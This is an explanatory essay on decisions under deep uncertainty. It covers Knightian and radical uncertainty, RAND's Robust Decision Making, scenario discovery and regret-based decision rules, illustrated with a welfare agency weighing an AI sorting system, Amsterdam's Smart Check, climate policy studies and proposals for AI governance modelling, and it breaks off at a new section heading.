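# Institutional and Technical Responses to Decisions under Deep Uncertainty

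## What is deep uncertainty, and what are the two responses to it?

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts use the term mostly for public decisions with long-term effects, in fields such as climate adaptation, water supply and transport, and increasingly for decisions that involve artificial intelligence. Proposed responses include better tools for analyzing these decisions and better institutions for making them.

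A welfare agency, for example, might have to decide whether an AI system should sort benefit applications, sending most to ordinary processing and the rest to investigators. The agency could leave the sorting to its caseworkers, give it to the system, or choose something in between. It doesn't know how many people will apply next year. That depends on the economy and perhaps on the system itself, since quick decisions could attract more applications, while fear of a false fraud accusation could deter eligible people. Applicants may learn which answers avoid an investigation. A court may accept the system, restrict it, or strike it down after two years of use. Caseworkers also make mistakes, so leaving the sorting to them carries risks too.

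### Risk and three kinds of uncertainty

Some of what the agency faces is ordinary risk. It knows from old files roughly what share of forms arrive incomplete, and it can hire staff to match, although it cannot tell which applicant will forget a bank statement. The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past records. Under uncertainty, they do not, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that it belongs to no such group. The agency's court case is uncertain in this sense because there is no large set of earlier rulings on this system under this law. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when nobody can assign a probability.

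The textbook rule for choosing under risk makes it easier to see what is missing. It gives each action *a* an expected value:

E(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*f*(*a*, *s*)), summed over all states *s*

*s* stands for a possible state of the world, such as a recession with a hostile court, *p*(*s*) for its probability, *f* for the model that links an action and a state to an outcome, and *v* for the value of that outcome. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest total. Under Knightian uncertainty, there is no *p*(*s*) to use in this calculation.

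Knight thought people would supply a probability anyway. When a single case is at issue, he wrote, they express their opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials and treat it like any other probability, so the distinction doesn't affect what they do. The distinction matters when cases are grouped. An insurer can pool measured risks until the total loss is nearly predictable, but unique judgements even out only a little when pooled. The agency's choice is a single case, and somebody in the meeting will surely offer a percentage for the court.

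The economists John Kay and Mervyn King object to that habit. Their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) replaces Knight's two terms with resolvable and radical uncertainty. People can remove resolvable uncertainty by looking something up, or describe it with a known distribution, as with the spin of a roulette wheel. They can do neither with radical uncertainty, a term that Kay and King use broadly to include vagueness, ambiguity and ill-defined problems. Kay and King go beyond Knight in remarking that people often do not know even the kinds of things that might happen. In the formula, the list of states is then incomplete. Any probabilities that add up to one over the listed states must be wrong, because some unknown share belongs to events that nobody has named. Their example of radical uncertainty more generally is COVID-19. People knew that pandemics were likely, but did not know enough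 to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Kay and King think that putting subjective probabilities on every possible event leads to "spurious precision".

Knight had partly recognised this too. He ended a list of the factors in uncertainty with occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they could hardly count as errors of judgement. More recent authors separate the two ideas. In *Dark Speculation*, a paper on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where analysts can list the events but not give their odds, and "radical uncertainty" for cases where they cannot complete the list.

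The phrase "deep uncertainty" has a different background, in work on policy over very long periods at RAND, an American research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, asked whether anyone could usefully analyse the effects of today's choices 25, 50 or 100 years out. Few people tried, they thought, because well-known failures of prediction had put them off, among them the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* study and the sudden, peaceful end of the Cold War that hardly anyone foresaw. Their diagnosis was that analysts had asked for the wrong thing. Any one story about the distant future is bound to be wrong, so a policy that planners have carefully optimised for a best-guess forecast may fail when the surprise comes. They defined deep uncertainty as the situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one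 or more of the following:

- the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to each other (*f* in the formula);
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters (*p*);
- how to value the alternative outcomes (*v*).

The institute's current introduction to the field, RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps all three parts almost unchanged.

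Amsterdam faced a decision similar to the agency's when it spent years building Smart Check, an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and described the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. After the city's data scientists reweighted the training data, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model beat caseworkers in internal tests. In a 2023 pilot on live applications, however, it did no better than caseworkers, flagged more people when the city had hoped it would flag fewer, and was now biased against Dutch nationals and women. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications,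 which may be too few to explain why the bias reversed. But the team had been wrong about how its own system would behave, even after testing it more than most such systems are tested, and this undermined the forecasts that depended on that behavior, including a saving of €2.4 million a year.

The values were also in dispute. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and some are incompatible, so a system that satisfies one will violate another. Amsterdam chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups, which is defensible but is a value judgment that data cannot settle. The people affected also differ in how they weigh speed against error. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, offered people in the United States and Britain a choice between a public servant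 and an AI program that would decide on benefits sooner but wrongly reject more claims. On average, the Americans would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and the British about 5. People who claimed benefits themselves were less willing than others to let the AI decide. The gap was modest, about six points on a 100-point scale in both countries, but it was in the same direction in every trade-off tested. Non-claimants also overestimated how far claimants would accept the AI, even when the researchers paid for accurate guesses. An agency that calibrated its system to average opinion would therefore favor the preferences of people who do not depend on it, probably without noticing.

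RAND's definition differs most from Knight's in counting unresolved disagreement as a source of deep uncertainty. Two economists who each hold a confident, carefully reasoned probability for a recession are not in Knightian uncertainty. But if their probabilities differ and neither can persuade the other, the agency that employs them is still deeply uncertain under RAND's definition. The parties to a decision may also disagree about how harmful a wrongful rejection is compared with a week's delay, and that disagreement would remain even if they knew every probability.

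### Decisions that AI shapes, and decisions about AI

Although Smart Check made no formal decisions, its label determined which department handled an application first, and therefore whether the applicant met an investigator at all. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city wrote that one employee checked whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, in a different department, made the final decision. The city concluded that there was no automated decision-making.

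An AI-mediated decision is one shaped by an AI system's score, forecast, ranking or advice, whoever formally makes it. Amsterdam's benefit decisions were AI-mediated. The city was aware of the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and it wrote work instructions and trained staff to counter it. The influence can also begin before an official opens the file. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that AI systems in welfare agencies, hospitals and schools help to define what a decision is about by representing need as a predicted cost and merit as a score. Even a careful official is then judging the cost or the score.

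Choosing whether to adopt such a system in the first place is instead a decision about AI policy, as is a government's choice to permit, restrict or insure some kind of AI. Carpenter and colleagues address such decisions. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes that have never happened, while insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost.

An agency can learn more from repetition about sorting applications than about adopting the system. It sorts thousands of applications, so if it follows up the results it can count its errors, and part of the problem becomes risk in Knight's sense. It decides on adoption only once or a few times, and courts, applicants and politicians all react to that decision. A good error rate on last year's files is therefore weak evidence that adopting the system is wise. An applicant can also see the decision on a single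 application quite differently from the agency. Knight observed that a consumer is "to himself, only one" while the producer sees a multitude, and he allowed that a person may well treat a case as isolated when a whole fortune is at stake, which is close to the position of a benefit claimant with no savings.

Both kinds of decision are debated together because the same bodies often make both, and because a policy choice sets the conditions for every AI-mediated decision that follows. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, treats governments' rules for AI and their own use of it as one problem. He borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The dilemma is that a government that acts early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm in the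 meantime. The welfare agency faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale, because it will learn most about the system by using it on people.

### The technical and the institutional response

A technical response extends human judgement with models, simulations, forecasts or decision-support systems. In the strong form of this response, the tools can settle the choice, because an agency with enough data and a good enough model can compute the best option and adopt it. Hardly anyone defends this position explicitly. It survives mostly as a working habit that RAND calls "predict-then-act", in which analysts forecast the future and then pick the policy that suits the forecast. Some of the sharpest critics of the strong position build tools for deep uncertainty themselves. RAND argues that predict-then-act makes experts overconfident, excludes other views and creates public distrust.

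Those people hold the moderate form, that tools extend judgement without replacing it. Lempert and colleagues called theirs "a prosthesis for the imagination". They argued that people are good at spotting patterns and framing new hypotheses, and know many things that do not fit into equations, but also readily ignore inconvenient facts. A computer can follow a long chain of assumptions to its end and search impartially for cases in which a favoured plan fails. Robust Decision Making, the RAND method that grew out of this work, stress-tests strategies over many possible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, states explicitly that its computation does not aim at better predictions. An agency working in this spirit would test each of its options against many combinations of caseload, applicant behaviour and court ruling, see where each one fails, and give the results to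 whoever must still make the decision. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, describes scientific evidence as an input to decisions that remain "value-laden".

An institutional response changes who may decide, the rules and norms they follow, how decisions are reviewed, and who is accountable for the result. The agency might give claimants a vote on whether to use the system, or let an outside auditor switch it off. The strong form of this view is that only institutions can settle the choice, and that improving the tool cannot make up for a decision made by the wrong people or one that nobody should have made. Some critics of Amsterdam's project held positions close to this view. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project had problems that no technical adjustment could fix, because it used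 past behaviour to judge future behaviour that is fundamentally unpredictable. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop. Amnesty International holds that public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing and refinement instead. According to the Pulitzer Center, Loek Berkers, a former data scientist on the team, objected that dropping the algorithm also meant choosing a flawed process, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council did not dispute the caseworkers' bias and said her group had always complained about it. Her answer is consistent, but it means that supporters of the strong institutional view must explain how to correct human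 error as well as machine error.

The moderate form of the institutional response puts institutions first but still allows technical methods. Ji accepts that estimates of a person's employability or health can be useful in ordinary decisions, but objects when a score makes an open future look settled. Xavier calls the governance of advanced AI a problem of institutional design and "not merely a technical issue of model performance", but his plan for public bodies includes monitoring what AI systems can do, logging their use and attacking them to find weaknesses. He has not tested the plan in practice.

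Most authors on either side hold a moderate version of their position, and many want both remedies. Knight already included both better prediction and the selection of particular people to bear uncertainty in his list of ways to deal with it. The two sides mainly disagree about which remedy depends on the other, which should come first, and which should get the money. A city that puts tools first builds the model and asks for approval once it works, while one that puts institutions first has its elected council decide whether it may profile applicants at all before anyone writes code. Amsterdam's council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin and about four years after design work had started. The city later put the cost at some €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, recalled discussing with a colleague what else that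 money could have paid for, such as more staff to deal with residents in person.

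## How do technical tools work when nobody knows the probabilities?

Analysts can learn from a computer model even when they cannot say how likely its results are. They run it under many assumptions, note where each option fails, and use the failures to design a better option. This reverses the order of predict-then-act, which begins with a forecast.

### From forecasts to stress tests

Predict-then-act requires everyone to agree on the assumptions before they discuss the decision. This makes a policy easy to block, because opponents can attack the forecast without discussing the policy. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), the parties start with a proposal, and analysts search for futures in which it would fail. People who disagree about the future can sometimes accept the same plan for different reasons. An economist who expects a recession and one who doesn't might both agree to let the welfare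 agency try its AI system in a single office first.

The method grew out of a dispute at RAND in the early 1980s over combat simulations. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and Britain sent a task force, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces each side had and there was plenty of time to run the models. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. Lempert, writing decades later, thinks they should have asked instead whether the models could help the British decide which forces to send and how to use them.

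In 1993 Steven Bankes, who helped to develop RDM, distinguished two uses of models. Analysts build a consolidative model from the known facts about a system, and once tests have confirmed it, they can use it as a substitute for that system. They use an exploratory model to work out what follows from each of many assumptions, without treating any of them as the right one. The agency cannot validate a model of how applicants will respond to a system they have never encountered, but it can still calculate what would happen if a tenth of them, or half, learned which answers avoid an investigation. Each result is an "if, then" statement that holds only if the model's equations are roughly right for that case, and running the model more times does not correct equations that are wrong.

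### The five steps of RDM

An RDM study begins with a table called XLRM, after the letters for its four entries. For the welfare agency it might look like this:

| | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the agency's control | Number of applications, how applicants adapt, court rulings, hidden errors in the system |
| L | Policy levers | Caseworkers only, full automation, AI advice, staff numbers, a rule for stopping |
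| R | Relationships, usually in a simulation model | How applications, staffing and error rates produce delays and wrongful rejections |
| M | Measures of performance | Weeks of waiting, wrongful accusations, cost |

First, analysts and the people who have a stake in the decision fill in the table together. Second, the analysts run the model for every strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures and store the results. Third, they search those results for the conditions that separate a strategy's successes from its failures. Fourth, they compare the strategies, for example by plotting each one's performance against the probability of the troublesome conditions, so that people can see what they would have to believe to prefer it. Fifth, they design new strategies that fix the weaknesses they have found, and test those too.

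The parties can go back and change the table at any point. A claimants' representative who sees the first results might object that nobody has measured the months people spend disproving a false accusation. The analysts would then add a row to M and run everything again. Lempert acknowledges that building the simulation often costs too much for RDM to be used, and he lists cheaper versions among the field's research needs.

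### Finding the conditions for failure

The search in step three is called scenario discovery. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, introduces the idea behind it with a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The planners wanted to meet all demand for water in at least 95% of years. Analysts worked backwards from that goal to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would miss it, and drew a line between "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only have to judge how likely the region is to end up on the dry side, which is easier than forecasting its climate in detail. The drawback is that a system that meets all demand in 94% of years and one that does so in 30% both count as failures.

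Most problems have more than two uncertainties. In their 2007 study of southern California's water supply, which Helgeson describes, Groves and Lempert considered 16 uncertain inputs and 24 management strategies. They tested a base plan, the best option under the state's projections, in 500 simulated futures running to 2030. In each future, they measured the plan's regret, the gap between its result and the best result available. They counted the plan as failing wherever another strategy cost less by more than a set amount.

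An algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) can look for patterns in such failures. It treats each simulated future as a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertainty. PRIM starts with a box around all the points. It shaves a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and then repeats. The slices are thin so that one poor cut early on does little harm. The user ends up with a series of shrinking boxes and chooses among them. A good box has high density, meaning that most of the points in it are failures, and high coverage, meaning that most of the failures fall inside it. It should also depend on few uncertainties, so that people can understand it. These aims conflict, and the user has to decide how to weigh them.

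The Californian study produced two boxes defined by only three of the sixteen uncertainties. In "Soft Landing" the plan bought more water than the region needed, and in "Rapid Growth" it bought too little. Together the boxes contained 75% of the failures. The plan failed in 63% of the futures in one box and 61% in the other, so an official who hears that it "fails under Rapid Growth" should know that it did well enough in more than a third of those futures. Helgeson presents this imprecision as a compromise that analysts accept because people can think about two named scenarios but not about sixteen dimensions.

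Helgeson also points out that the boxes describe the weaknesses of one favoured plan, so they may be a poor guide to the weaknesses of other plans. Analysts can reply that they repeat the exercise for a different plan. But decision theorists generally expect people to settle on one description of the problem before evaluating the options, and repeating the exercise produces several. Helgeson argues more broadly that decision theory usually takes the list of options and possible states as given, while methods such as RDM mainly help people draw up that list.

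### Plans that change on a signal

The strategies that emerge from step five are usually adaptive. Planners decide now what to do first, what to watch, and what to do if it changes. A signpost is something they monitor to learn whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and a trigger is the value of the signpost at which they take an action prepared in advance. In Helgeson's example, a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, the signpost was emissions from aircraft using the airport, and an increase of more than 10% would trigger higher landing fees for the dirtier planes. The plan also covered dangers that managers could prepare for immediately. They would pay for insulation because a new runway was certain to bring noise, and attract other carriers in case the airline KLM moved its hub to Paris.

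Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP) combines this kind of planning with a map of possible routes. For each action, planners estimate the conditions under which it would stop meeting their goals, and which other actions they could then switch to. They can estimate these conditions more reliably than the dates when they will occur. A dyke built for half a metre of sea-level rise might last until 2070 or until 2120, depending on how fast the sea rises. Planners use the map to choose first steps that leave good routes open, as the Dutch Delta Programme does for flood protection and fresh water.

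The agency's map would show how hard each option is to reverse, which a comparison of error rates could miss. If the agency uses AI advice and keeps its caseworkers, it can return to the old procedure within weeks. If it automates fully and lets them go, returning would take a year or more of hiring and training. The agency could use successful appeals as its signpost and suspend the system once they passed 5% of rejections. But claimants who do not know that an algorithm flagged them, or who cannot afford to appeal, will not do so, and the signpost would not detect errors in their cases.

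### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) assess RDM and illustrate it with an early study by Robalino and Lempert (2000). Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government that taxes carbon should also subsidise clean technology. Standard economic theory favours the tax. But a subsidy could help if buyers avoid a new technology because they know little about it, and if the technology would become cheaper once many of them had bought it. Nobody knew how strong these effects were.

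The model simulated producers who chose among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions and learned from their own experience and from each other. It had thirty uncertain inputs. A search algorithm looked for combinations of inputs that differed as much as possible while still reproducing economic growth and the market shares of energy technologies from 1950 to 2000. The search produced 1,611 futures, in which mid-twenty-first-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. Matching the historical record had therefore done little to narrow the range of future emissions.

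Robalino and Lempert compared four strategies: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax and the subsidy followed rules that responded to events. The tax rose at a fixed annual rate, but no faster than the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and it fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended permanently once the technology either reached a target market share or missed a minimum share by a deadline.

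They measured each strategy's regret in terms of world economic output. No action and the subsidy alone consistently did worse than the tax, whether alone or combined with the subsidy. The tax alone did best where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, but the combination was only slightly worse there. Elsewhere the combination did best, sometimes by a lot. Mogensen and Thorstad point to a chart showing which of the two is better for different probabilities of high climate damage and of obstacles to new technology. The combination is better when both probabilities are moderate or high. Readers who disagree about the probabilities can each use the chart with their own.

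The main comparison varied only a few of the thirty inputs, so a second algorithm searched the rest for plausible futures that would overturn the conclusion. It ran for most of the time the authors spent writing their paper and found none. This is good evidence about the model but weak evidence about anything outside it, such as whether later legislatures would end a failed subsidy on time, as the study assumed.

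### Rules for choosing, and a worked example

"Low regret over many futures" is still a vague instruction, but decision theorists have several exact rules for choosing without known probabilities. Here, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* in future *s*, and *n* is the number of futures.

- Maximin, from Abraham Wald: choose the *a* with the highest worst score, max*ₐ* min*ₛ* *u*(*a*, *s*).
- Minimax regret, from Leonard Savage: choose the *a* with the smallest largest regret, min*ₐ* max*ₛ* [max*_b* *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)], where *b* runs over all the available actions.
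- Equal weighting, from Pierre-Simon Laplace: choose the *a* with the highest average, max*ₐ* (1/*n*) Σ*ₛ* *u*(*a*, *s*).
- The domain criterion, from Martin Starr: consider every possible set of probabilities *p*(*s*), and choose the *a* that has the highest expected value, Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*), for the largest share of them. A simpler version counts the futures in which each action is best.

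Suppose the welfare agency scores three options in four futures. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Regret stands in brackets.

| | Model accurate | Caseload shifts | Applicants game it | Systematic error found late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers only | 50 (50) | 45 (15) | 50 (0) | 50 (0) |
| Full automation | 100 (0) | 50 (10) | 30 (20) | 0 (50) |
| AI advises, with staged rollout and a stop rule | 80 (20) | 60 (0) | 45 (5) | 35 (15) |

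Under maximin, the agency keeps its caseworkers because their worst score is 45, compared with 35 for AI advice and 0 for automation. Under minimax regret, it chooses AI advice, which never falls more than 20 points short of the best option, while each of the others can fall 50 short. It also chooses AI advice under equal weighting, where AI advice averages 55, caseworkers 48.75 and automation 45.

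The two versions of the domain criterion rank the options differently. Caseworkers come first on the simple count, because they are best in two of the four futures and each of the other options is best in one. But AI advice has the highest expected value for about 63% of all possible sets of probabilities, because it does fairly well almost everywhere. RDM studies often count the futures in which regret stays below a threshold instead. If the agency accepts a regret of up to 20, AI advice passes in all four futures and each of the others passes in three. If it accepts only 10, each option passes in two.

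The agency has done the scoring so far, but claimants may think it has greatly underrated the harm of an error that goes unnoticed for years while people repay money they never owed. They might rescore the last column as 50 for caseworkers, −60 for automation and −10 for AI advice, and leave the other scores unchanged.

| | Caseworkers | Automation | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score, before → after | 45 → 45 | 0 → −60 | 35 → −10 |
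| Largest regret | 50 → 50 | 50 → 110 | 20 → 60 |
| Average score | 48.75 → 48.75 | 45 → 30 | 55 → 43.75 |
| Share of probability sets in which it is best | 23% → 58% | 14% → 11% | 63% → 31% |

Minimax regret and equal weighting now both favour caseworkers. The only changes are how bad one outcome is judged to be and who made that judgment; the AI system and the applicants are the same. AI advice was robust across the four futures but not across the two sets of values. An agency that showed its council only the first table could truthfully say it had tested the plan against every future on its list, but the council would not see that the result depends on whose values are used.

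Lempert and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They originally defined a robust strategy as one with small regret under different measures of value as well as in different futures. An analyst who follows this definition would show the council both tables, and could also use the dispute to set a design target. If a better stop rule caught errors early enough to lift AI advice from −10 to above 10 in the last column, AI advice would again come out ahead under both rules, even on the claimants' scale. If no such stop rule exists, the council cannot use the calculation to decide whose scale to use.

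Regret also depends, awkwardly, on which options are listed. Suppose the agency added a fourth option to its table, scoring 0 in the first three futures and 100 in the last. Nobody would choose it, since its largest regret is 100. But it would raise the best score in the last future, increasing the regret of AI advice there from 15 to 65, and minimax regret would then favour caseworkers. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the result by adding an option that has no chance of being chosen.

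### One hundred climate models

Robalino and Lempert varied the inputs of one model, whereas Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used 100 different models in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built these by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then tested every path in every model and looked for the path whose largest regret was smallest.

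That path ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% do not get there until after 2100. Under the chosen path, warming peaks at 2.2°C on average and between 1.8 and 2.6°C depending on the model. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. The chosen path cuts emissions fast because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The greatest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth permanently. When Rennels and colleagues gave less weight to the distant future, the paths generally became less strict, but emitting too much still caused more regret than emitting too little.

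They also calculated the path with the best average result over the 100 models, and it ends net emissions nearly thirty years after the minimax regret path. They conclude that averaging models leads to weaker policy than guarding against regret. But when they chose the path with the smallest average regret instead of the smallest maximum, it too reached zero in 2050. On a fixed list of options, the option with the smallest average regret always has the highest average score, because average regret is the average of the best available scores, which is the same for every option, minus the option's own average. (In the agency's first table the best scores average 65, so AI advice, with 55, has an average regret of 10.) The two climate paths differ because Rennels and colleagues chose one from their 100 candidates and found the other by searching all possible paths. The gap between these two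 paths therefore reflects the list of candidates more than an attitude to regret, and the list may also explain some of the difference between minimax regret and averaging.

The choice of models also matters, because minimax regret depends on the extreme cases. The study uses five quite different models of climate damage, but its two cost models come from the same earlier model and differ only in when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. A very pessimistic cost model might have produced large regrets from cutting emissions too fast. Rennels and colleagues say they found few cost models that would fit their framework. They also left out learning, so each path stays fixed until 2300 whatever happens. The asymmetry makes a reasonable case for faster cuts, but the 2050 result depends on which models and candidate paths the study included.

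### Is robustness a rational standard?

People who develop RDM sometimes say that it only clarifies a decision and leaves the choice to others. But they have also recommended robustness and "satisficing", or settling for a good enough result, as suitable standards under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what could justify that recommendation.

The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway. The argument for choosing a robust policy instead is that a policy that is best under one guess may be disastrous under another that the evidence does not rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad find this intuitive, and think it also counts against rules that assess a policy only under the most pessimistic set of probabilities, since how the policy does under moderate ones then makes no difference.

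They then suggest that robustness may depend on hidden probabilities. Anyone who counts the futures in which a strategy does well gives each future the same weight. Suppose the agency's analysts split "systematic error found late" into three futures, for errors that affect migrants, single parents and the self-employed, and keep the original scores in each. With six futures, the average for AI advice falls to 48.3 and the average for caseworkers rises to 49.2, so equal weighting favours caseworkers, although nobody has learned anything new. Splitting futures doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, but those rules depend on extremes. Starr's criterion still assumes equal weights, but applies them to sets of probabilities instead of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may have an answer. In practice, the objection means that analysts should report how they sampled their futures.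 The 1,611 futures in the carbon tax study, for example, were as varied as the algorithm could make them, so a count of them doesn't measure likelihood.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for good enough when Starr's criterion, which counts the cases in which an option is best, is already robust. They suggest an analogy with approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. Each future, or each plausible set of probabilities, counts as a voter, and the robust option is the one with the most approvals. Under this defence, somebody must still decide what counts as acceptable, and that decision can change which option wins. If the agency requires a score of 40, caseworkers are acceptable in all four original futures and AI advice in three. If it requires 60, AI advice is acceptable in two and caseworkers in none.

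It is too early to tell from experience whether these tools lead to good decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the tools are recent and that the effects of the decisions take decades to appear. Experiments show how people use and perceive the tools today, but not whether the decisions turn out well.

### Rules of thumb for institutions

In *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a summary of his longer paper *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* (2025), Thorstad proposes treating these methods as heuristics, or practical procedures for reaching a decision, rather than as definitions of the right choice. He thinks institutions often have good reason to use them. His example is London's plan to protect the Thames estuary from flooding until 2100. The city could flood if the walls are too low and would waste billions of pounds if they are too high, but climate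 models give little reliable guidance about local conditions so far ahead.

Like other heuristics, the methods ignore some information and draw only some of the conclusions that the rest supports. They also cover the whole decision process, from finding options to deciding when to stop, as does a shopper's rule of buying the first decent apple. But that rule suits a person with little time and little at stake. Institutions face higher stakes, deliberate in groups and can do more analysis than a shopper, and Thorstad adds that they have a greater need to explain their decisions.

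This gives Thorstad an answer to people who ask why an agency shouldn't simply maximise expected value. Calculating expected values need not be the best way to find the right action, even if the right action is the one with the highest expected value. A probabilistic model good enough for the Thames would be extremely expensive, and many consultants would refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. Other critics complain that the methods only repackage old rules such as maximin. Thorstad replies that what is new is the work done before anyone applies a rule, which agrees with Helgeson's account.

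Thorstad's interpretation greatly reduces the need to prove that one criterion is uniquely rational. When maximin and minimax regret disagree, an agency can treat the disagreement as a reason to examine the options more closely. But a heuristic is justified only if it works, and Thorstad's argument that these methods work is mainly that they suit the circumstances of institutions. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a record of good decisions, which he and Mogensen had said does not yet exist for long-term policy.

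### Futures that nobody has listed

All of these calculations start from a list of futures. Software can combine the entries on the XLRM table in ways no person would have thought of, but it cannot add an uncertainty that nobody has entered. This is a serious limit when the decisions concern advanced AI, where Carpenter and colleagues believe that many of the possible harms have never happened and that nobody has thought of them. They warn of the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's name for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

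They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Their procedure, "dark speculation", is meant to help people imagine events in the third group before they happen. The scenario writers and the insurance underwriters work in rounds. After each round, the organisers publish the story with the underwriters' estimates of its probability and cost, which also take account of real events. The writers then start another story. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, at eleven on a Tuesday morning.

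The simplest version of their mathematics treats total losses up to time *t* as a sum:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

*N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If one kind of catastrophe happens at an average rate λ and causes an average loss ξ, its expected loss by then is λ × ξ × *t*. A kind that nobody has imagined adds nothing to the estimate, however large its real λ and ξ may be, so an analyst who relies only on the historical record will tend to underestimate the loss. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the procedure can also calm exaggerated fears, because a story with every step spelled out may prove very unlikely. They want to keep the storytellers independent of the underwriters.

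This differs from RDM because it reintroduces probabilities, and does so for events with no track record. The underwriters' figures could give false comfort to readers who forget how they were produced. The mathematical model also assumes that people never forget an imagined event and that each story contains everything needed to value it. The organisers cannot count the scenarios they have yet to write. Analysts using RDM could use the stories without the probabilities, by adding each new catastrophe to their list of futures and checking which strategies survive it.

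### Proposals for AI governance

A few people who work on AI risk have proposed exploratory modelling for AI policy. One proposal is a simulation in which AI developers, users from different social groups and regulators each follow their own rules. Analysts could tighten or loosen the regulation across thousands of runs to see when unfair treatment persists. Researchers have also begun to use language models as the agents in such simulations. Under another proposal, policy institutes would share a model of political and technological shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Each institute would prepare responses in advance, with signposts to show when to use them.

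These are still only plans, and neither comes with a working model or any results. When the second was written, in 2026, its author knew of nobody doing such modelling for AI governance. Carpenter and colleagues have a procedure and a mathematical analysis of it, but they report no completed rounds with real underwriters. The shared-model proposal also warns that governments and companies may keep the most useful signposts secret until it is too late to react, and that institutes that now make different mistakes might all make the same one if they relied on the same model.

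AI policy is also harder to model than the problems analysts developed these methods for. Engineers understand the reservoirs and rainfall in a water model well, even if they cannot predict the weather in 2050. A model of AI governance would consist mostly of guesses about how companies, governments and users behave. The carbon tax study came closest to that situation. Its futures still differed by a factor of ten in emissions, even though each had to match fifty years of data, which nobody has for the regulation of advanced AI.

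## Can AI forecasts and simulations reach beyond past experience?

Robust Decision Making does not require forecasts, but officials still want them, and language models can now produce one on almost any subject. The welfare agency could use a model to predict how the court will rule, or what applicants will do once the AI system is sorting their forms. The prediction would be based on records of the past, and some critics think this makes it unreliable under deep uncertainty, when the future may not resemble those records.

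### Theories that run ahead of the data

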